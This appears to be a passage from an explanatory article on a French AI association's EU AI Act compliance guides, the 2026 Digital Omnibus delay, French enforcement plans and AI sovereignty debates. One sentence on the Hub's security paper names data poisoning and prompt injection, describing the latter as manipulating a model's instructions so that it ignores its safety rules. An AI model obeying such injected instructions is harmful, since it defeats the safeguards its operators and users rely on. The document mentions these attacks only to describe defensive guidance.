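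Alongside these steps, the company should appoint a pool of experts, set up governance, train staff and document its compliance. The order makes sense because a company cannot know its duties until it knows which systems it has and whether it is their provider or deployer.

Some dates in the 2024 version's calendar are wrong or out of date. It puts the Act's entry into force on 2 August 2024 instead of 1 August. More seriously, it gives August 2026 and August 2027 for the high-risk duties, which the Digital Omnibus on AI has since postponed. It also gives the second half of 2025 as the expected date for harmonised standards. It is unconfirmed whether the Hub has issued a corrected version, so the 2024 one is not a safe basis for companies' planning.

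After the calendar, the compass group published a sheet of key definitions in September 2024. In March 2025 it published another on how to identify AI projects and screen them for risk.

### *Premiers pas vers l'IA de Confiance*

*Premiers pas vers l'IA de Confiance* ("first steps towards trustworthy AI") is the Hub's fullest guide to organising this work. The 50-page guide is undated, but it cites work from May 2025 and probably appeared that summer. The Hub produced it with the consultancy Wavestone, which employed seven of the 18 people named as leaders or contributors. The others came from organisations including La Poste, SNCF, the nuclear safety authority and two companies that test AI systems, Numalis and Giskard.

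The paper is written for large organisations and recommends that they start by reviewing their existing practices and what their staff know about AI. They then define their principles and set up a trustworthy AI committee with technical, legal, human resources and business members. In one proposed arrangement, this committee meets every two months, a project committee meets monthly, project teams meet twice a month, and senior executives settle disputes. A company with 20 employees would need a much simpler arrangement, and the paper leaves small organisations for later work.

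The next step is to compile a register of every AI system, including those still in development. The authors warn about "shadow AI", which staff use without approval. It can enter through a small software subscription that a department buys on its own, or through an AI function that a supplier adds to a product without changing the contract. The IT department will not see all of these, so whoever compiles the register has to question every team.

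A short questionnaire, typically 10 to 30 questions, then picks out the systems that need closer study. It covers the AI Act's risk classes, personal data, cybersecurity and any other risk the organisation cares about. Data protection officers, security specialists and project teams assess the selected systems in detail, decide on controls and repeat the work at each stage of each system's life.

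The paper has organisations complete the questionnaire only once, when they first identify a system, although it also warns about functions added later. An update can turn an ordinary document tool into one that evaluates job candidates, which would change its risk class. Repeating the questionnaire after major updates would catch such changes.

On staff training, they advise adapting the content to each job, keeping sessions short and frequent, and strengthening critical thinking. They support this advice with the claim that a skill stayed useful for 30 years in 1987 but lasts only two today, but they cite no publication that readers could check. They also say the AI Act requires building trustworthy AI principles into project management, which is untrue for most AI systems.

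For protection against attacks, the authors refer to a paper by the Hub's AI security group, *Analyse des attaques sur les systèmes de l'IA*, whose second version dates from May 2025. The paper proposes preventive measures for each stage of development and remedies for attacks. Such attacks include poisoning the training data and prompt injection, in which someone manipulates a model's instructions to make it ignore its safety rules.

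### Example: a tool that ranks job applicants

If a private French company buys software that reads CVs and ranks applicants, its first step under the calendar is to enter the tool in its register, with the supplier, purpose, data and users. It should also check whether its existing recruitment software has gained a similar function.

The recruitment tool is high-risk under Annex III. The exemption for narrow tasks doesn't apply, since ranking people by their suitability for a job involves profiling. The employer is the deployer because it only uses the tool. If the tool also infers emotions from video interviews, the employer must disable that function, because the Commission's guidelines apply the ban on workplace emotion recognition to recruitment.

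The calendar's third step is to list the duties. The employer's main duties are in Article 26 of the Act, and Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. Apart from the logs, the Act rarely prescribes what a deployer's records should look like, so the right-hand column suggests evidence the employer could show an inspector.

| Duty | Useful record |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | Instructions, chosen settings and contract |
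| Assign competent people to oversee the tool | Their names, training and power to overrule a ranking |
| Use relevant and representative input data, where the employer controls the data | Description of the data entered |
| Monitor the tool and report serious problems | Incident register and messages to the provider and authorities |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Retention settings |
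| Tell applicants that the tool helps to make decisions about them | Notice in the job advertisement |
| Explain the tool's role to a rejected applicant who is entitled to ask | Reply procedure and reasons for the decision |

For the parts that are the provider's responsibility, the Hub and Wavestone advise buyers to obtain compliance documents, independent evaluations of bias and security, and contract clauses on transparency. The contract matters because the Act entitles a deployer to instructions for use, but not to the provider's whole technical file.

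The employer should also test the rankings itself. According to the guide, Amazon's teams spent three years trying to fix a CV-screening tool that discriminated against women for technical jobs, and the company then abandoned it. In a pilot, recruiters could assess a sample of applications without seeing the tool's scores, then look for differences between groups.

Other laws apply regardless of the AI Act's timetable. The employer may need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, and French labour law requires it to discuss new technology with staff representatives. The ethics guide advises preferring consent as the legal basis for personal data where possible, but this would be a poor fit here because an applicant who fears missing out on the job cannot easily refuse. The European data protection guidelines that the ethics group recommends also treat such consent as problematic.

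Neither the calendar nor the Wavestone guide lists the deployer's duties in the table, so the employer must consult the Act or a lawyer for the most important step. The guide also suggests the head of human resources could supervise the trustworthy AI committee. In this case, that person's department would be using the tool, so someone else should approve it.

### Paid training and evidence of use

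Companies can also buy a one-day workshop on their own premises, which the Hub advertises in Hub France IA's *EU AI Act*. It costs €2,580 per person before tax, or €2,150 for members. Participants review their AI systems, look for gaps, discuss how to deal with suppliers and draft a compliance plan. Unlike the free guides, the Hub can adapt the workshop to the company's own documents and cases. The workshop does not lead to a certificate.

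There is little evidence of how widely companies use the free material. BNP Paribas (2022) publicised the risk paper and Société Générale presented it to others, but both banks had helped write it. The ethics guide carries a public-domain licence, so a company can copy its checklists into internal procedures without telling the Hub or naming the source.

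## The AI Act's revision and French AI policy, 2025–2026

When the Hub published its calendar in July 2024, companies had two years to prepare for the Annex III duties. With ten months left, the European AI Forum asked the European Commission for more time. The Commission had invited comments on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments it was preparing to simplify EU laws on data, cybersecurity and AI. It then put most of the AI Act changes into a separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

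### The Forum's demands

The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), a consultation response dated 14 October, included these demands:

- postpone the high-risk duties and their penalties by at least 12 to 24 months
- remove Article 4, the duty to give staff adequate knowledge of AI, or clarify what it requires
- stop requiring providers to register systems that escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3)
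- presume that a system complies once it has successfully completed a regulatory sandbox

The case for delay rested on harmonised standards, which the Forum thought were unlikely to be ready well before August 2026. Even if they came out in the first half of that year, companies would have only a couple of months to apply them. The Forum cited "previous studies", which it did not name, as estimating that this work takes 12 months or more.

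Late standards were a problem for providers, but a weaker reason to postpone every high-risk duty, because several duties do not depend on them. For example, an employer does not need a standard to keep a recruitment tool's logs or appoint people to oversee it.

Under the registration rule, a provider can decide alone that its system is exempt, for example because it only converts CVs to a common layout, but must then enter it in an EU database. The Forum saw no need to register a system that was not high-risk.

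A company that completes a sandbox gets written confirmation from the authority, which it can use as evidence of compliance. The Forum argued that a presumption of conformity, like the one for harmonised standards, would encourage startups to take part. But updates or new training data can change an AI system after testing, and the Forum did not suggest when the presumption should end.

These are the Forum's positions, and it is unconfirmed whether the Hub published its own view of the revision. The Forum's president, Daniel Abbou, welcomed the Commission's draft in the European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025), a press release of 20 November. The release attributes several of the demands to the "AI Federal Association", a literal translation of KI Bundesverband's name, so it probably started as a German press release and is poor evidence of what the Hub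 thought.

The Hub had supported a slower timetable in 2023 and a gradual introduction of the law in 2024, so it may well have favoured the delay. Its view of Article 4 is harder to guess, because it sells training on the AI Act and its guides advise companies to train their staff.

### The case against delay

On 9 July 2025, before the Forum sent its response, 43 associations wrote to three European commissioners, asking them not to delay or reopen the Act. The signatories included EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, and BEUC, which represents national consumer organisations. Stieffatre's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* reports that they argued even limited changes could weaken fundamental rights and legal certainty, and that they saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work.

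BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made a more detailed case in February, responding to the Commission's draft. BEUC said a delay would leave people exposed to high-risk systems for longer and undermine the work of companies that had already prepared. It also repeated an accusation that the companies asking for more time were largely responsible for the standards being late.

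BEUC supported that accusation with a joint letter it had itself signed in July, so the letter is not independent evidence. The accusation also fits the Hub poorly, because the Hub had run workshops with AFNOR to bring more French companies into standards work, and there is no sign that it slowed the drafting.

BEUC had a stronger argument on registration. Providers that claim the Article 6(3) exemption must document their reasons anyway, so registration adds little work. Without it, authorities could not see how often companies used the exemption or in which sectors. Companies that misjudged their systems would also gain an advantage over those that accepted the full duties. The Forum did not estimate the cost of registration.

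BEUC argued on Article 4 that staff who do not understand a system cannot prevent its misuse. It said the lack of enforcement cases only showed that the authorities were still setting up. The Forum complained that companies did not know how much training would satisfy the law. Clearer guidance could have met both concerns.

Each side said its approach would help small European companies. The Forum said that preparing a high-risk system for compliance could cost tens of thousands of euros, which large competitors could absorb more easily. The Commission made a similar argument, and BEUC replied that the changes would mainly benefit the companies that dominate the data industry, none of them European. Both could be right, because a delay spares a startup a cost that might put it out of business, but saves more in total for a large company with many high-risk products.

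### What changed in July 2026

The EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI on 24 July 2026, nine days before the Annex III duties were due to start. Two law firms, in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), summarised the final text. The Forum got its delay, but less of what it wanted elsewhere:

| Subject | The Forum's demand | The final regulation |
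|---|---|---|
| Annex III duties | Delay of at least 12 to 24 months | From 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (16 months) |
| Annex I duties | Delay of at least 12 to 24 months | From 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (12 months) |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Remove or clarify | Kept, but companies need only support staff's knowledge, with no set level |
| Registration of exempted systems | Remove | Removal unconfirmed |
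| Sandboxes | Presumption of conformity | Presumption unconfirmed; deadline for national sandboxes moved to August 2027 |
| Sensitive data used to detect bias | Allow it where "necessary" | Allowed for more types of system, but only where "strictly necessary" |
| AI in regulated products | Apply the duties through each sector's own law | Done for machinery only |

The Commission's draft would have removed the registration duty. Neither law firm lists its removal among the final changes, which suggests, but does not prove, that the duty survived. A provider that relies on the exemption should check the amended Act before deciding not to register. The firms also do not mention a presumption of conformity after a sandbox, though Orrick notes that the sandbox rules changed.

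The Commission had also wanted to abolish companies' direct duty under Article 4 and leave governments to encourage training, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping the duty in a softer form. The Commission must now publish practical examples of compliance, so the result is closer to the clarification the Forum had asked for instead of removal.

The new high-risk dates are fixed. Under the Commission's draft, the Annex III duties would have started six months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest. If it had confirmed this on 1 October 2026, companies would have had to comply from April 2027. The Parliament and the Council rejected this and kept only the final dates. BEUC had asked for any delay to be unconditional, so it also got something it wanted.

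Fixed dates help companies plan but do not guarantee that the standards will be ready. If the work takes at least 12 months, as the Forum estimated, providers of Annex III systems needed the standards by 2 December 2026. It is unclear how many were available by then.

The postponement also lets more private-sector systems avoid the high-risk duties, because systems already on the market when the duties start have to comply only after a significant design change. A startup that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling that version without complying, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 must comply in full. The employer in the recruitment example may never have to meet its postponed Article 26 duties if its tool was on the market before December 2027 and does not change significantly, though data protection and labour law still apply.

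The new Annex III date is three years and four months after the Act entered into force, longer than the three years the Hub supported in its 2023 position paper.

The Council and the Parliament also tightened the law during the negotiations by adding new bans. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent. Providers of generative AI systems on the market before August 2026 had until the same day to start marking their output as artificial.

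The regulation also extended some of the relief for small companies to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and meet limits on turnover or assets. They can use simpler technical documentation and face lower maximum fines. Abbou had welcomed the idea, saying it would help fast-growing companies. BEUC had opposed it, arguing that a company's size is a poor indicator of the harm its systems can do. The Hub's largest members, such as La Poste and SNCF, are too big to qualify.

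### Who enforces the Act in France

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to designate market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check AI systems and can penalise companies that break the rules. France missed the deadline. On 9 September 2025 the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, the DGE, published a plan to share the work among 17 existing authorities. *EU AI Act Implementation*, an article on the legal research site AI-Regulation.com, counts the uses of AI that each would supervise. Three bodies would cover most of them:

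- the CNIL, the data protection authority, with 15 uses
- the DGCCRF, which handles consumer protection and fraud, with 14
- ARCOM, the broadcasting and online media regulator, with seven

The DGE would coordinate strategy, and the DGCCRF would coordinate day-to-day work. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, a government centre of digital expertise, would lend technical staff to the others, so that 17 bodies would not compete for the same few specialists. Most companies would deal with a regulator they already knew. The drawback is that the DGCCRF and ARCOM would share nearly all their AI work with at least one other authority.

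The plan needs a law, and the government has tried to pass one through the broad bills it uses to align French law with EU rules. It removed the list of authorities from the first bill before sending it to Parliament in November 2025. According to the Sénat's *Ddadue 2026* (2026), a committee summary from February, the article on AI did little more than state that AI systems were subject to the EU regulation. The committee expected the government to add the authorities by amendment and wanted a debate on the division of powers.

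The Senate passed the bill at first reading on 18 February 2026, according to Sénat's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne* (2026). On 25 November, the economy minister presented another bill to adapt French law to EU law to the cabinet, according to Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026). actuEL Direction juridique's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain* (2026), published on 3 December, lists the AI Act among the subjects of the new bill's 52 articles and notes that Parliament had still not adopted the earlier bill. It is unconfirmed whether the new bill keeps the plan for 17 authorities.

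Sixteen months after the deadline, neither bill had become law. This is less urgent because the high-risk duties have been postponed, but other parts of the Act already apply, including the bans and the transparency rules. French regulators can still use their older powers. For example, the CNIL can act when a banned practice also breaks data protection law.

Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office will take over sole supervision of most AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model behind them. The AI Office would therefore supervise Mistral AI's chatbot, while national authorities would still supervise a recruitment tool that a French startup builds on Mistral's model. Many of the Hub's startup members probably build on other companies' models, so they have more reason than Mistral to want France to settle its list.

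### The Hub's place in French policy

The Hub claims an advisory role to the national AI coordinator, the official responsible for France's AI strategy, but no outside source confirms what the role involves. There is better evidence that it took part in a Franco-German meeting of AI executives at the French embassy's residence in Berlin. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, lists the Hub among 37 participants, alongside companies such as SAP, Siemens, Thales and BNP Paribas. The list dates the meeting to 24 January without giving a year, but it most likely took place in 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris.

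The German AI association KI Bundesverband and the German industry federation BDI were also there. The Hub was the only French business association on the list, which included neither France Digitale nor Numeum. The invitation suggests that the French government saw the Hub as a natural counterpart to KI Bundesverband, though one invitation does not make it more influential than the other two French associations.

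The three associations overlap, but they have different members and purposes:

| Association | Members | Main purpose | Example of its role in AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hub | AI startups, large companies that use AI, public bodies, schools and consultancies | Speed up the adoption of AI | Took part in the Franco-German dialogue |
| France Digitale | Startups and investors | Help startups grow and raise money | Supported the AFNOR and Hub project on standards |
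| Numeum | Software publishers, IT services firms and other digital companies | Represent the digital industry, including as employers | Raised concerns about foundation-model rules in 2023 |

The Hub stands out mainly because many of its members buy AI. This gives it practical knowledge of both sides of a contract, but probably makes it harder to take a firm position when buyers' and suppliers' interests conflict. Its yearly map of French AI startups avoids that problem and is useful to officials, investors and buyers.

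In Brussels, the Hub seems to depend largely on the European AI Forum. In mid-2026, the Commission announced the members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which gives technical advice to the Commission and to the AI Board, where the member states sit. The European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2026) reports that the Commission chose 174 experts and organisations from more than 700 applicants. It names the European AI Forum and the German, Lithuanian and Czech associations among them, but not the Hub.

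The newsletter does not present its list as complete, so the Hub could still be a member. But the same issue has a French section on the Hub's activities that month, and it does not mention a seat, which the Hub would have had good reason to announce. If the Hub has no seat, it can advise the Commission only through the European AI Forum, while the German association can also do so directly.

### Sovereign AI and foreign models

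The same newsletter shows how important sovereignty had become for both organisations by June 2026. The United States had restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, which the European AI Forum took as proof that a decision made abroad could cut European companies and governments off from technology they relied on. It called for a summit to agree on a binding plan to invest more in European models, check how far public bodies depended on foreign AI, and favour European AI and cloud services in public purchasing.

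The Hub promoted the same cause less confrontationally. It supported the Digital Sovereignty Forum, a conference in Paris on 30 June and 1 July, and planned to join its panels. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, was the event's patron. Earlier in June, the Hub had presented 15 French AI startups at the VivaTech trade fair, along with European projects including AI-on-Demand and the AI Factories.

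The Hub also aims to speed up AI adoption, and the quickest way for a company to adopt AI may be to subscribe to an American model. The number of Hub members that do so is unknown. The working group for the Hub's own white paper on AI, democracy and sovereignty relied on commercial chatbots for part of its work, even though it defined sovereignty as independence from foreign or private interests. Even a French chatbot would not have met that definition, because a private company would still control it.

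The definition is too strict to guide most purchases. A more practical test is what would happen if the supplier withdrew. The chatbot used for the white paper could have been replaced by another chatbot or by manual work. A public service that had built its benefits system around one foreign model could not replace it so easily. The European AI Forum's proposals are closer to this test because they focus on public bodies and critical infrastructure. They would allow a company to use an American model for routine work without contradicting the call for sovereignty.

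The Hub's members also have different commercial interests. French suppliers of models and cloud services would gain customers if public buyers had to favour European products. Members that buy AI, such as La Poste and SNCF, might pay more or have to accept a weaker model. Both groups can easily support a promise of "sovereign" AI until the Hub has to say who should accept the higher prices or weaker models.
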